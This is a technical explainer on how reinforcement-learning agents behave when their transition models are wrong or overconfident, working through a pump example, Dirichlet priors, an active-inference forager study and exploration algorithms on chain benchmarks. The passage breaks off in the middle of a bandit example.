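# Agents with wrong transition models: extreme priors, inertia and the cost of false dynamics

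## What a transition model is and how it can be wrong

A transition model gives the probability of each situation that could follow when an agent takes a particular action in a particular situation. Planning agents use such models to compare actions before trying them. Engineers write some transition models by hand and agents estimate others from experience, and in both cases the probabilities can differ from how the environment behaves. An agent with a false model may repeat one bad action until it fails, switch between actions for no good reason, or, quite often, do exactly what it would have done with a true model.

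Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from interaction to act for long-run reward. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes model-based methods, which first build a model of the environment's dynamics and then use it to work out how to act, from model-free methods, which learn how to act directly from data. False transition models are a problem for model-based methods. Researchers often call a learned transition model a world model, especially when it is a neural network, although *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

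### A pump with two speeds

Suppose an agent runs a pump, hour by hour. The pump is in one of two states, working or broken. While it works, the agent has two actions, slow and fast. A slow hour earns a reward of 2 and a fast hour a reward of 3, but fast running is more likely to end in a breakdown, and a broken pump stays broken and earns nothing. The transition model for a working pump is a table with one row per action:

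| Action | Working next hour | Broken next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fast | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. With γ = 0.9 and one-hour steps, a reward one hour away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two hours away for 0.81. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how far ahead rewards matter to the agent, which in this example is 10 hours.

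The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Under this equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, each weighted by its probability in the table. Value iteration, one of the two standard ways to solve the equation, starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. On the first pass, fast is worth 3 and slow is worth 2, since only the immediate reward counts. Fast still leads on the second pass, 4.89 to 4.57, but slow moves ahead on the third, 6.18 to 6.08, and stays ahead. The value of a working pump converges to 13.79, compared with 8.11 for running it fast every hour.

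Only those two policies are worth comparing, because a process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that fixes one action for each state, as Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) recall in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*.

In this calculation, the planner uses only the numbers in its table, whether or not they match the real pump. Work on active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience for agents that predict and act, therefore uses separate terms for the environment and the agent's model of it. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses "generative process" for the environment that produces the agent's observations and "generative model" for the agent's own representation of that environment. The generative model has one table of next-state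 probabilities per action, and it may initially differ greatly from the generative process.

### Value error and regret

Suppose the agent's model has the slow row right and the fast row wrong. The real pump still survives a fast hour with probability 0.70.

| Believed chance of surviving a fast hour | Predicted value of always running fast | Agent's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.30 | slow | 0 |
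| 0.70 (true) | 8.11 | slow | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10.71 | slow | 0 |
| 0.90 | 15.79 | fast | 5.68 |
| 1.00 | 30.00 | fast | 5.68 |

Value error is the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. For always running fast, it is 2.60 in the row for 0.80 and almost 22 in the bottom row. Regret is the value that the agent loses in the real environment by following its chosen policy instead of the best one. It stays at zero until the believed chance passes about 0.87, when the agent switches to running fast and regret jumps to 5.68. Even worse beliefs don't increase the regret, because the agent is already running fast.

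So a prediction can be badly wrong and still do no harm. The error an agent can tolerate without choosing a worse action depends on the action gap, the difference in true value between the best action and the next best. If every predicted action value is within ε of the true one, a gap larger than 2ε guarantees that the agent picks the best action. With a smaller gap it may pick wrongly, but it then loses at most 2ε in value at that decision. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes informally that a larger gap makes the agent less likely to confuse the actions but increases the loss if it does. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a similar result for one class of control problems. The loss is exactly zero in any state where value falls steeply enough, relative to the estimation error, as the action moves away from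 the best one.

That is only somewhat reassuring, because the same error in the transition probabilities can produce a larger error in value over a longer horizon.

### Four faults

Agents with beliefs of 0.90 and 1.00 have the same regret, but they may respond very differently once pumps start to break. It helps to distinguish four faults.

The mildest error is a table with wrong probabilities that still gives every possible outcome some chance. Ordinary estimation routinely produces such tables. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest learned model, which divides the number of times a next state followed an action in a given state by the number of times the agent tried that action there. If two of ten fast hours end in breakdowns, the model estimates the chance of avoiding a breakdown at 0.80, when the true chance is 0.70. More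 data will bring the estimate closer to the truth.

A table can also assign zero probability to an outcome that does occur. After a single fast hour without a breakdown, for example, the tally puts the chance of a breakdown at 0. A breakdown in the tenth fast hour would raise that estimate to 0.10, but a zero is harder to revise under other update rules.

The table does not show overconfidence, because a believed survival chance of 0.95 may be a guess or a firm conviction. Song and colleagues distinguish risk in the environment, such as pumps breaking at random, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. An overconfident agent has less epistemic uncertainty than its evidence warrants. It may make the same plan as a doubtful agent, but new evidence will change its beliefs less.

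Finally, the truth may lie outside the class of models that the agent can represent. If the chance of a breakdown really depends on the hours since the last service, a table with only the states "working" and "broken" will be wrong whatever its entries. Luo and colleagues give a common example from neural networks, where a deterministic model cannot capture randomness in the environment because it outputs a single next state. Very broad priors have the same limit. The learner in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) starts with a probability distribution over the infinitely many Markov decision processes possible with the states, actions and rewards its designers have listed, which excludes any process that needs another state.

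The usual word for any of these is "misspecified", which hides an important difference in what the agent can learn. An agent can still learn the true dynamics if its model treats them as improbable, but if the model excludes them, the agent can at best approximate them.

A misspecified model can be useful, and designers sometimes build in a false assumption on purpose. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm that Luo and colleagues describe, assumes that any action the agent has rarely tried in a state will keep it in that state and give the maximum reward. This is almost always false, but it leads the agent to try the action. After a set number of trials, R-MAX replaces the assumption with observed averages.

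### Why evidence cannot revive a zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after data D:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the agent's probability for H before the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the agent considers two: fast running breaks a pump 30% of the time (which is true), or 5% of the time. It gives the true hypothesis a prior of 0 and the false one a prior of 1. It then runs three new pumps fast, and all three break in their first hour:

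$$\frac{0.3^3 \times 0}{0.3^3 \times 0 + 0.05^3 \times 1} = \frac{0}{0.000125} = 0$$

If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, even a hundred breakdowns leave its probability at zero, because each observation only changes the number that multiplies the zero. With a prior of one in a thousand, the three breakdowns raise its probability to about 18%, and a fourth makes it more likely than not. The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. Proofs that a Bayesian learner will eventually act well often assume a prior that gives the true model some positive probability, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call a "grain of truth".

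The effect of a zero probability depends on whether it is in a transition model or in the agent's belief about which model is right. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that running a pump fast never breaks it, and gives the remaining 1% to the hypothesis that it breaks the pump 30% of the time. One breakdown completely refutes the favoured hypothesis, which gave that event no chance. This extreme model is therefore the easiest kind to correct, as long as the agent keeps some doubt about it. If the agent were 100% sure, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, and what the program did next would depend on how it was written. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues, 2024) reports that extreme values left a simulated agent unable to learn under certain conditions.

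### Imagined counts

Two hypotheses are too few for a real table, where a row can hold any set of probabilities that sum to 1. The usual prior over such rows is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter $\phi_i$ for each possible next state, and its density at a row $p$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\phi_i - 1}$. Before the agent has any real data, the parameters represent imaginary experience. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) treats them as counts, as if the agent had already seen outcome $i$ happen $\phi_i$ times, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likens them to a memory of past experiences.

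The predicted probability of an outcome is its count divided by the sum of the counts, and each real observation adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred.

Two agents both expect a pump to survive a fast hour with probability 0.95, but one has counts of 19 for working and 1 for broken, while the other has 1,900 and 100. Their tables and first plans are identical. After one breakdown, the agent with few counts raises its probability of another from 5% to 9.5% (2/21), while the agent with many raises it from 5% to only 5.05% (101/2001). The sum of the counts, 20 for the first agent and 2,000 for the second, is the concentration of the prior, and it measures overconfidence. Both agents can still learn the true probability, but the one with 2,000 imaginary observations needs far more real ones to do so.

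Spreading the counts evenly can also slow learning. One count for each of a thousand possible next states amounts to a thousand imagined observations, most of them of things that never happen. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* notes that in large state spaces, an agent with such a prior can need many examples to learn that most states are highly unlikely to follow.

If an outcome's count is exactly zero, the distribution, taken strictly, rules that outcome out, and Bayes' rule is undefined if it occurs. But a program that just adds 1 to the count will recover, so whether an agent can learn from the outcome can depend on how the update is coded.

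An agent can also include its counts in the state it plans over, which makes the problem a Bayes-adaptive decision process. The planner can then work out that trying an action now will improve its choices later. But the computation can grow quickly. With two physical states, the number of combinations of state and counts that the planner may have to consider can double with every step it looks ahead.

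### Inertia and erratic behaviour

An observer who cannot inspect the model can still watch the agent's behaviour. An agent shows inertia when it keeps the same action or policy even though the results are poor or a better one exists. It behaves erratically when it switches or oscillates between actions in a way the task does not require.

Both definitions depend on the task as well as the pattern of actions. An agent that runs its pump slowly for a thousand hours shows no inertia, because slow is best, but one that keeps running each new pump fast until it breaks does show inertia. (Albarracin and colleagues use "inertia" more loosely. They also apply it to steady eating in a simulated world where food never runs out, which they call adequate there.) A few fast hours early on may be sensible exploration, but changing speed every hour is erratic when neither the pump nor the agent's knowledge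 has changed.

Several different faults can produce either pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the fault. An agent might keep wrecking pumps because its prior gives the true dynamics zero probability, because its prior carries as much weight as 2,000 observations, because its transition table has no state for wear, or because its model never updates on what it observes.

Inertia can also keep an agent from correcting the error that causes it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that an agent's policy affects which data it collects and so what it can learn. An agent that gives the pump a 0.10 probability of surviving an hour of fast running will always run it slow and never find out that the estimate is wrong. With the pump as described, the agent loses no value as a result. If fast running were as safe as slow running, the agent would lose 6.90 in value through the same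 uncorrected belief.

The questions to put to each case, from a simulated forager to agents built on language models, are therefore these:

- What was wrong in the transition model, and did it exclude the truth or only make it improbable?
- What did the agent then do?
- What did that cost, in regret where anyone has measured it?
- Could experience have corrected the model, and would the agent's own policy have let it have that experience?

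## A simulated forager whose transition probabilities were set to 0 and 1

Albarracin and colleagues simulated a forager that decided at every step whether to eat, and found that it couldn't learn under certain conditions. In one version, they filled its transition model with incorrect probabilities of 0 and 1. With learning off, the agent ate at every step until the food was gone, then starved. With learning on, it mostly survived but sometimes stayed stuck, so a false certainty about food isn't enough by itself to starve the agent. The extreme values seem to have caused the inertia, though the experiment is weaker evidence for that than it first appears.

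### How an active inference agent chooses

Active inference treats perception, learning and action as approximate Bayesian inference. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes an agent whose model includes a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state, and an array B, the transition model. Instead of a reward, the agent has a distribution C over observations, which gives high probability to those it should seek.

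The agent scores sequences of actions, which this literature calls policies and which are plans in ordinary English. The score is the expected free energy, and lower is better. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, write it for a plan π at one future step as

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln P(o \mid C)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big]$$

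Here Q denotes the agent's predictions of states s and observations o. The first term is large when the plan leads to observations that are improbable under C. The other term is the expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the state. An agent can take the plan with the lowest G, or sample plans with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta G}$, where a larger β favours the best plan more strongly.

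B affects both terms, because it produces the predictions. If B holds only 0s and 1s and the agent is sure of its present state, it predicts every later state with certainty. No observation can change its belief, so the information gain is zero for every plan and the agent chooses by its preferences alone. pymdp's grid-world tutorial turns on a further bonus for plans that would help the agent learn the tables themselves. Albarracin and colleagues don't mention using such a bonus.

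### The forager and its two worlds

The simulated forager was built with pymdp, a Python library that Conor Heins and colleagues presented in *pymdp* (2022) as the first open-source package for active inference with discrete states.

In the static world, food is present or absent, the agent is hungry or satiated, and eating satiates the agent whenever food is present. The food never runs out. The agent observes both states exactly and prefers to be satiated and to see food.

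The changing world has three levels of food (none, some, abundant) and three of satiety. Eating lowers food by one level and raises satiety by one, and not eating does the reverse. The agent starts half satiated with abundant food and compares three-step plans. It strongly prefers full satiety and is indifferent to how much food remains, so it has a reason to save food only if its model connects food now to meals later. Its A matrix gives a high probability to the correct reading and lower ones to neighbouring levels.

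| World | B at the start | Learning | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Correct | Off | Eats at every step and stays satiated |
| Static | Wrong, and A wrong too | Off | Eats erratically, satiety fluctuates |
| Changing | Intended values | Off | Eats too little or too much, and dies |
| Changing | Random | On | Alternates, and survives after an initial phase |
| Changing | Wrong 0s and 1s | Off | Eats at every step, and starves |
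| Changing | Wrong extreme or high values | On | Mostly survives, sometimes stays stuck |

In the changing world as described, eating always lowers the food by one level, so a perfectly accurate B would also consist of 0s and 1s. B's accuracy depends on where the 0s and 1s are, and Albarracin and colleagues don't list the entries they used.

The static world shows how a wrong model can produce erratic behaviour. Eating is always the best action there, so any switching must come from the agent. But both matrices, A and B, were wrong, and errors in A alone could have made the agent misjudge its present state. The errors also did little harm, since food stayed available throughout.

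The sampling rule may explain why some wrong tables lead to switching and others to repetition. If a table gives eating and not eating equal scores, an agent that samples its plans chooses each with equal probability and switches at random. If the scores are far apart, the agent repeats itself. Albarracin and colleagues don't report the plan scores, so this is only a plausible explanation for their runs.

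### A table in which food never runs out

The following table is an illustration, not the one in the study. Suppose that the forager's model is right about everything except what eating does to the food supply:

| Food before eating | True food afterwards | Food afterwards in the false model |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Some | Abundant |
| Some | None | Some |
| None | None | None |

Each entry has probability 1. Suppose also that eating from an empty store lowers satiety by one level, as waiting does, and that the agent dies when satiety reaches zero. Let its preferences give probability 0.9 to full satiety and 0.05 to each lower level.

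The agent has eight three-step plans. In the false model, eating three times gives full satiety at all three steps, for a score of 3 × (−ln 0.9), or about 0.32. Any plan with a wait in it has at least one step below full satiety and scores at least 3.2. With β = 1, eating three times is 18 times as likely as the next best plan. The agent eats, and if it keeps trusting the prediction, it does so again at every step:

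| After meal | Real food | Real satiety | Predicted food | Predicted satiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | 2 | Abundant | 2 |
| 2 | None | 2 | Abundant | 2 |
| 3 | None | 1 | Abundant | 2 |
| 4 | None | 0 (dead) | Abundant | 2 |

A planner with the true table also starts by eating, but it soon alternates between eating and waiting and never starves.

The false table is fatal only if the agent also fails to notice that the food is gone. If it reads the food level correctly before each decision, it sees that the store is empty after two meals. Even in the false model, eating from an empty store fails and waiting brings food back, so the agent waits. It then eats what has grown and waits again, so it survives indefinitely and its completely wrong belief about depletion does it no harm.

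### Two ways to miss an empty store

One way to miss the empty store is for the prediction to overrule the observation. To update its belief about the state, the agent multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability, from A, of the observation in that state. Say that A gives a correct reading 90% of the time at the two ends of the scale and 80% in the middle, with all errors going to neighbouring levels. After the first meal the agent predicts abundant food with certainty, but the food is at "some" and it observes "some":

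- abundant: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- some: 0.8 × 0 = 0
- none: 0.1 × 0 = 0

After normalising, the agent still assigns a probability of 1 to food being abundant. It treats a correct reading as a sensor error because its transition model gives the only other explanation a probability of 0.

After the second meal the agent observes "none", which A makes impossible when food is abundant. All three products are zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Programs that work with logarithms often avoid this by replacing each zero with a tiny number. With 10⁻¹⁶ in place of the zeros in both A and the prediction, the belief comes out at 50% abundant, 5% some and 45% none. These figures depend on which tiny numbers the programmer chooses, and a larger one in B than in A would have made "none" clearly the most probable state. If the sensor had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading a full store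 as empty, the agent would have remained certain of abundance.

The forager could also observe the empty store correctly and still miss the problem, if its satiety table did not depend on food. Albarracin and colleagues first describe B as having independent parts, so that the next level of satiety depends only on the present level and the action. In their account of learning, however, satiety also depends on food. If the simulation used the independent version, the agent would expect a meal to satisfy it whether or not there was any food. Since it has no preference about food, it would then eat at every step, whether the probabilities were 0.9 or 1. Learning would not fully correct this model, because a table without a column for food could only average the meals that satisfied the agent with those that didn't.

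### How fast the forager's update corrects a false certainty

When learning is on, the forager changes B after each step. As Albarracin and colleagues describe it, the program adds a learning rate η to the probability of the transition that just occurred, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Before the update the probabilities for a given state and action sum to 1, and afterwards they sum to 1 + η. So rescaling divides every entry by 1 + η. The entry for the observed outcome goes from $p$ to $(p+\eta)/(1+\eta)$, and every other entry goes from $q$ to $q/(1+\eta)$. If the model starts out certain of an outcome that never happens, then after n observations of something else its probability is

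$$q_n = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^n}$$

At η = 0.1, the false certainty falls to 0.51 after seven observations and drops below one half, to 0.47, after eight. Getting below one half takes two observations at η = 0.5 and 70 at η = 0.01. The description of the update doesn't give a value for η.

This rule has no zero-probability trap, because the program adds to an entry where Bayes' rule would multiply it. At η = 0.1, a true outcome that starts at 0 rises to 0.09 after one observation. For that first observation, the rule matches a Dirichlet prior with a concentration of 10. A Dirichlet learner's concentration would then grow by 1 with each observation, and the learner would need 11 observations to get the false outcome below one half. Under the additive rule, the concentration in effect resets to 10 after each observation. The rule therefore doesn't track how much evidence supports a probability,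 so the forager can't hold one entry more firmly than another.

Albarracin and colleagues attribute the forager's failure to recover to the inertia of its transitions, without saying which conditions caused it. At least two could have contributed. First, the forager gets few chances to correct any particular entry. In the illustration, an agent that always eats does so from an abundant store only once before it dies, so at η = 0.1 the false entry for that situation would take about eight lives to correct, provided the agent carried its table from one life to the next. Second, an agent that never waits gets no data about waiting.

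The program might also have recorded the wrong transitions. Albarracin and colleagues write that the agent infers its state from each observation and then records the transition from the previous state. If both states in that record are inferred, a forager that observes "some" and infers "abundant" will record a move from abundant to abundant, and the false transition probability will never fall.

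Something similar seems to happen in pymdp's *T-Maze Demo*, where a simulated rat looks for cheese in one of two arms. The cheese never moves during a trial, so the true probability that it stays put is 1. In one 50-step run, the agent starts with random values in both its transition tables and much of its observation model. For cheese in the left arm, where it really was, the learned probability of staying rises from 0.899 to 0.995. For cheese in the right arm, it falls from 0.555 to 0.387. The cheese was never on the right in that run, so the agent can only have learned this when it wrongly gave some probability to the cheese being there. According to pymdp's grid-world tutorial, learning the observation model (A) and the transition model (B) together from flat priors should not be expected to work in general.

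### Does pymdp block learning at zeros?

The library's code could also keep an extreme table from changing. Unlike the forager's rule, pymdp's older learning module updates Dirichlet parameters, the imagined counts behind the probabilities. If the module multiplies each new count by a mask that is 0 wherever the current probability is 0, an outcome that starts with zero probability will stay at zero. Whether it does this is unconfirmed. The forager would be unaffected if its program matched the description, because Albarracin and colleagues used pymdp for the agent but describe their own additive update for B.

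The maze demo avoids this problem by adding 0.3 to every count for outcomes and cues before the agent learns its observation matrix, including counts that are zero in the true environment. An entry that would have been 1 becomes 0.68, and the two impossible alternatives get 0.16 each. After ten steps, the agent has raised the correct entry for its starting location to 0.87. The agent is somewhat less accurate at first, but no entry starts at zero, where it might be unable to revise it.

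### What the forager runs can show

To measure the cost of the extreme values, one would compare the agent that had them with one that had the intended values, with learning off in both. Albarracin and colleagues report an agent with the intended values and no learning, and it died too. In some runs it hardly ate, and in others it ate until the food was gone. Agents without learning also did badly when the researchers changed other settings. With a strong preference for food as well as satiety, the agent died quickly in most runs. It lasted around three steps when food grew back at half the speed, and it died almost at once when it planned only one step ahead. Agents without learning normally starved, so the deaths can't be attributed to the 0s and 1s.

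The control agent may not have had the intended matrix. The methods describe a predefined B for it, but a later figure caption describes the values in the same plots as randomly set. The illustration gives some reason to doubt that the control's table was correct, since a three-step planner with the true table survives there without any learning. If the table was correct, some other part of the agent must have caused its failure, perhaps the missing link between food and satiety. If it was random, the experiment only compares two false models.

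The evidence for recovery has a similar gap. Albarracin and colleagues write that the learning agent was overall able to pull itself out of high values and survive. But in their example plots, the run that recovers began from "high but non-extreme values", while the agent dies in the plots with probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The additive rule should lift an exact zero as easily as a small probability, so perhaps the two starting points would differ little, but the plots don't test this.

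The experiments are also small, with runs of ten steps, survival curves for random starting tables that average ten agents, and mostly example plots for the other results. In the main text, the successful learner's satiety is between 0 and 1, but in the caption for its example run, it never reaches 0. No one has calculated regret for any of these agents. The study does show fairly well that learning helped. Agents that began with random tables came to survive all ten steps consistently, and agents in the harsher world went from surviving about three steps to surviving all ten.

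A better test would give three agents the same sensors, preferences and random seeds, with learning turned off. The first would have the true transition table, the second a false table of 0s and 1s, and the third the same false table with the 1s lowered to 0.9 and the 0s raised to 0.05. If the softened table did much less harm than the original false table, the harm would come mainly from the extreme values. If it did about as much, the harm would come mainly from the false belief itself.

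### Later agents with wrong or learned models

Cooper and Velasquez tested a milder error, in the observation model A rather than the transition model B. In the Tiger problem, an agent must open one of two doors, with a penalty of 100 if it finds a tiger and a reward of 10 if it doesn't. It can first listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and is 85% accurate. Cooper and Velasquez varied the accuracy the agent assumed from 70% to 95%. The agent still succeeded in at least 96.7% of episodes, compared with 99.6% when it assumed the correct 85%.

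A diagnosis task with four possible conditions and two tests was more sensitive to wrong beliefs about accuracy. An agent that knew the tests were 80% accurate succeeded in 97.4% of episodes. Its success rate was no worse when it believed they were 75% accurate, but fell to about 89% when it believed 65%, 85% or 90%. Cooper and Velasquez suggest that the information-gain term partially protects against overconfidence because it still encourages the agent to gather evidence, but their comparison offers little support for this. A planner without the term scored 89.0% with the correct accuracy and 87.9% when it believed 90%, so on this task the error removed most of the advantage that information gain had provided. On Tiger, with the largest overestimate, the two agents were 0.2 percentage points apart.

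None of this carries over directly to the forager. In both tasks the hidden state stays fixed throughout an episode and the agent's tests don't alter it, so there is no food supply to misjudge. An agent that trusts its tests too much may commit too early, but it can't deplete a resource it will need later.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares agents that know their past actions with agents that must infer them from observations. Both kinds learn the transition dynamics in two navigation tasks. An agent that is unsure which action it took can update the transition table for the wrong action, but the action-unaware agents still achieved comparable performance. However, they started out not knowing the dynamics, and learning from there is much easier than learning after starting out certain of the wrong dynamics.

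*Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference* (Casamayor Pujol, Sedlak and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much an imperfect B reduces performance. In the study, one active inference agent controlled each service in a data-processing pipeline. The agents could read the state of their service directly, so A was an identity matrix and any error had to be in B. With transition models that the researchers had already tested, the agents met over 90% of their service targets, such as keeping processor use under a limit. When they had to learn the models during deployment, they met around 80%. The gap of about ten percentage points includes both the mistakes the agents made while their tables were poor and any errors that remained afterwards. It would probably be larger for an agent that first had to unlearn a false certainty.

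## A learner that starts with a confident but false prior

The forager's update rule made every entry in its table equally easy to change. A Bayesian learner that counts transitions can hold a false belief for much longer, because real observations must outweigh the imagined ones in its prior. How long the belief lasts depends on how many imagined observations the prior contains and whether the agent ever takes the action that would test the belief.

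### Learning time with Dirichlet counts

Suppose a Dirichlet prior with concentration k gives some outcome a probability of 0.01, and the outcome then occurs every time. The prior count for that outcome is 0.01k, so after n observations the estimate is

$$\frac{0.01k + n}{k + n}$$

Setting this to one half gives n = 0.98k, which is 98 observations for k = 100 and 9,800 for k = 10,000. Reaching 0.9 takes n = 8.9k, which is 890 observations for k = 100 and 89,000 for k = 10,000.

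The starting probability makes little difference. With 0.001 in place of 0.01, the estimate reaches one half after 0.998k observations. By contrast, the agent with two hypotheses about its pump needed only four breakdowns to overturn odds of a thousand to one, because it could switch directly from one hypothesis to the other. A Dirichlet prior covers every probability between 0 and 1, and when k is high nearly all of its weight lies close to 0.01, so the estimate has to move through the values in between.

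An agent may change its behaviour well before its estimate is accurate. If the pump breaks in 30% of fast hours but the agent initially expects only 5%, it switches to running the pump slow once its estimate passes about 13%. This takes roughly 0.48k fast hours, which means fewer than ten hours and about three broken pumps when k = 20, and about 950 hours and 285 broken pumps when k = 2,000.

All of this assumes that the agent keeps taking the action. The usual Dirichlet model has a separate row of counts for each action in each state, so an hour of slow running adds nothing to the row for fast. That is why the agent that wrongly avoided fast running could never correct its estimate of 0.10. A low concentration wouldn't help. With k = 1, one successful fast hour would raise the estimate to 0.55, but the agent never runs fast if it always picks the best action according to its current table.

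To escape its false prior, the agent needs a reason to take an action that looks worse. Learning algorithms supply that reason in different ways, and some work much less well when the prior is confident.

### Five algorithms on a five-state chain

Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, used a standard benchmark to test a learner that starts with a confident but false prior. The agent moves along a chain of five states. Action *a* moves it one state forward, or keeps it in the last state. Action *b* returns it to the start. With probability 0.2, the agent performs the other action instead of the one it chose. The reward is 0.2 for returning to the start, 1 for staying in the last state, and 0 for everything else.

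The best policy is always to choose *a*, which earns about 368 over 1,000 steps. An agent that always chose *b* would repeatedly collect the small reward and earn about 160.

The agents knew the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Each algorithm plans as if its current beliefs were final, and adds some form of optimism so that it still explores. The table gives each algorithm's average total reward over the first 1,000 steps, at its best parameter setting. The Bayesian algorithms started from a very weak uniform prior, with a count of 0.02 for each possible next state.

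| Algorithm | Source of exploration | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| POT | Imagined favourable transitions, their number adjusted to the agent's beliefs | 347.5 |
| BOLT | A fixed number of imagined favourable transitions | 345.7 |
| BEB | A bonus reward for actions with low counts | 342.3 |
| MBIE-EB | A similar bonus, without a prior | 336.5 |
| VBRB | A bonus based on the variance of the agent's beliefs | 326.4 |

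POT was the new algorithm. Kawaguchi and Araya-López then made the uniform prior stronger by raising its counts. The transition table still gave each of the five states a probability of 0.2, so the experiment isolates overconfidence, which the forager runs did not. The prior also didn't exclude the truth. For a transition whose true probability is 0.8, the estimate passes one half after about k observations of that action in that state.

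The strong false prior reversed the ranking, and VBRB went from worst to best while POT did worst. The prior misled POT, BOLT and BEB to a similar extent, so most of the difference was between VBRB and the other three. Kawaguchi and Araya-López plot these totals but don't tabulate them, so the order is clearer than the size of the loss.

BOLT's formula shows how a confident prior can outweigh optimism. At its best setting, BOLT adds 1.4 imagined observations of the most favourable next state. Under the weak prior, this raises that state's probability from 0.20 to 0.95, and the agent explores. If the prior's counts summed to 100, the same 1.4 observations would raise it to only 0.21. The agent would then plan as though its actions hardly affected where it went. Only the immediate reward would distinguish the actions, and in four of the five states *b* earns more, averaging 0.16 against 0.04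 for the other action.

VBRB is guaranteed, with high probability, to act nearly optimally in the real environment on all but a limited number of steps. BEB and BOLT instead approximate an ideal Bayesian agent, which explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile, and POT aims at a greedier version of that agent. If the prior is false, an agent that relies on it will misjudge how much exploration is worthwhile.

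A confident prior helps when it is correct. When priors were built from the correct transition probabilities, POT earned more than 350 with one equivalent to only 0.035 observations, while BOLT needed one equivalent to 0.33. The chain task also favors VBRB somewhat because, as Kawaguchi and Araya-López note, it doesn't penalize excessive exploration much. VBRB's advantage under a false prior might shrink or disappear in a task where each unnecessary test greatly reduced the reward.

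### Posterior sampling on a ten-state chain

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, found almost no sensitivity to the strength of a uniform prior. Before each episode, a posterior sampling agent draws one Markov decision process at random from its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that process until the episode ends, then updates its beliefs. An action that looks second-best on average can look best in a particular draw, so the agent sometimes tries it.

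Their chain was harder to explore. The agent starts at one end, and only the policy of always moving right has a positive expected reward. An inefficient explorer needs twice as many episodes for each added state. Posterior sampling found the best policy for every chain length they tried, from 2 to 100 states, with all ten random seeds.

On a chain of ten states, Osband and Van Roy then varied the counts in the uniform prior and found the algorithm "extremely robust over several orders of magnitude". The agent did badly on some random seeds, but only when a different setting made it treat each observed reward as very precise and so change its beliefs about rewards too quickly.

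Different time scales probably explain much of the contrast with the 2013 result. A thousand steps spread evenly over the five-state chain would give each of its ten state-action pairs only 100 observations, so a prior worth 100 imagined observations would outweigh the real data for much of the test. Osband and Van Roy ran their main chain experiments for up to ten million episodes. If their tests of prior strength were anywhere near as long, real data would have outweighed even a prior worth 10,000 observations for any action the agent kept trying.

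The agents also differed in what could keep them exploring. In the 2013 chain they knew the rewards, so when the table made both actions look alike, they chose *b* for its small immediate reward. Osband and Van Roy's agent had to learn the rewards too, so its random draws could make either action look better even when its transition beliefs were nearly fixed.

Neither experiment used a prior that assigned high probability to bad outcomes from the best action. A uniform prior is wrong about where actions lead, but equally wrong about all of them, so robustness to it is weak evidence of robustness to a prior that steers the agent away from one particular action.

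### A safe option and a small doubt

The effect of such a prior is easier to see in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and its choices don't change any state. Posterior sampling in this setting is usually called Thompson sampling.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent with two actions, the first of which it knows pays 1/2 on average. It thinks the second probably pays nothing, but gives a small probability ε to its paying 1 every time. In the paper's example, the second action does pay nothing. Suppose instead that it is the better action, and that ε is one in a thousand.

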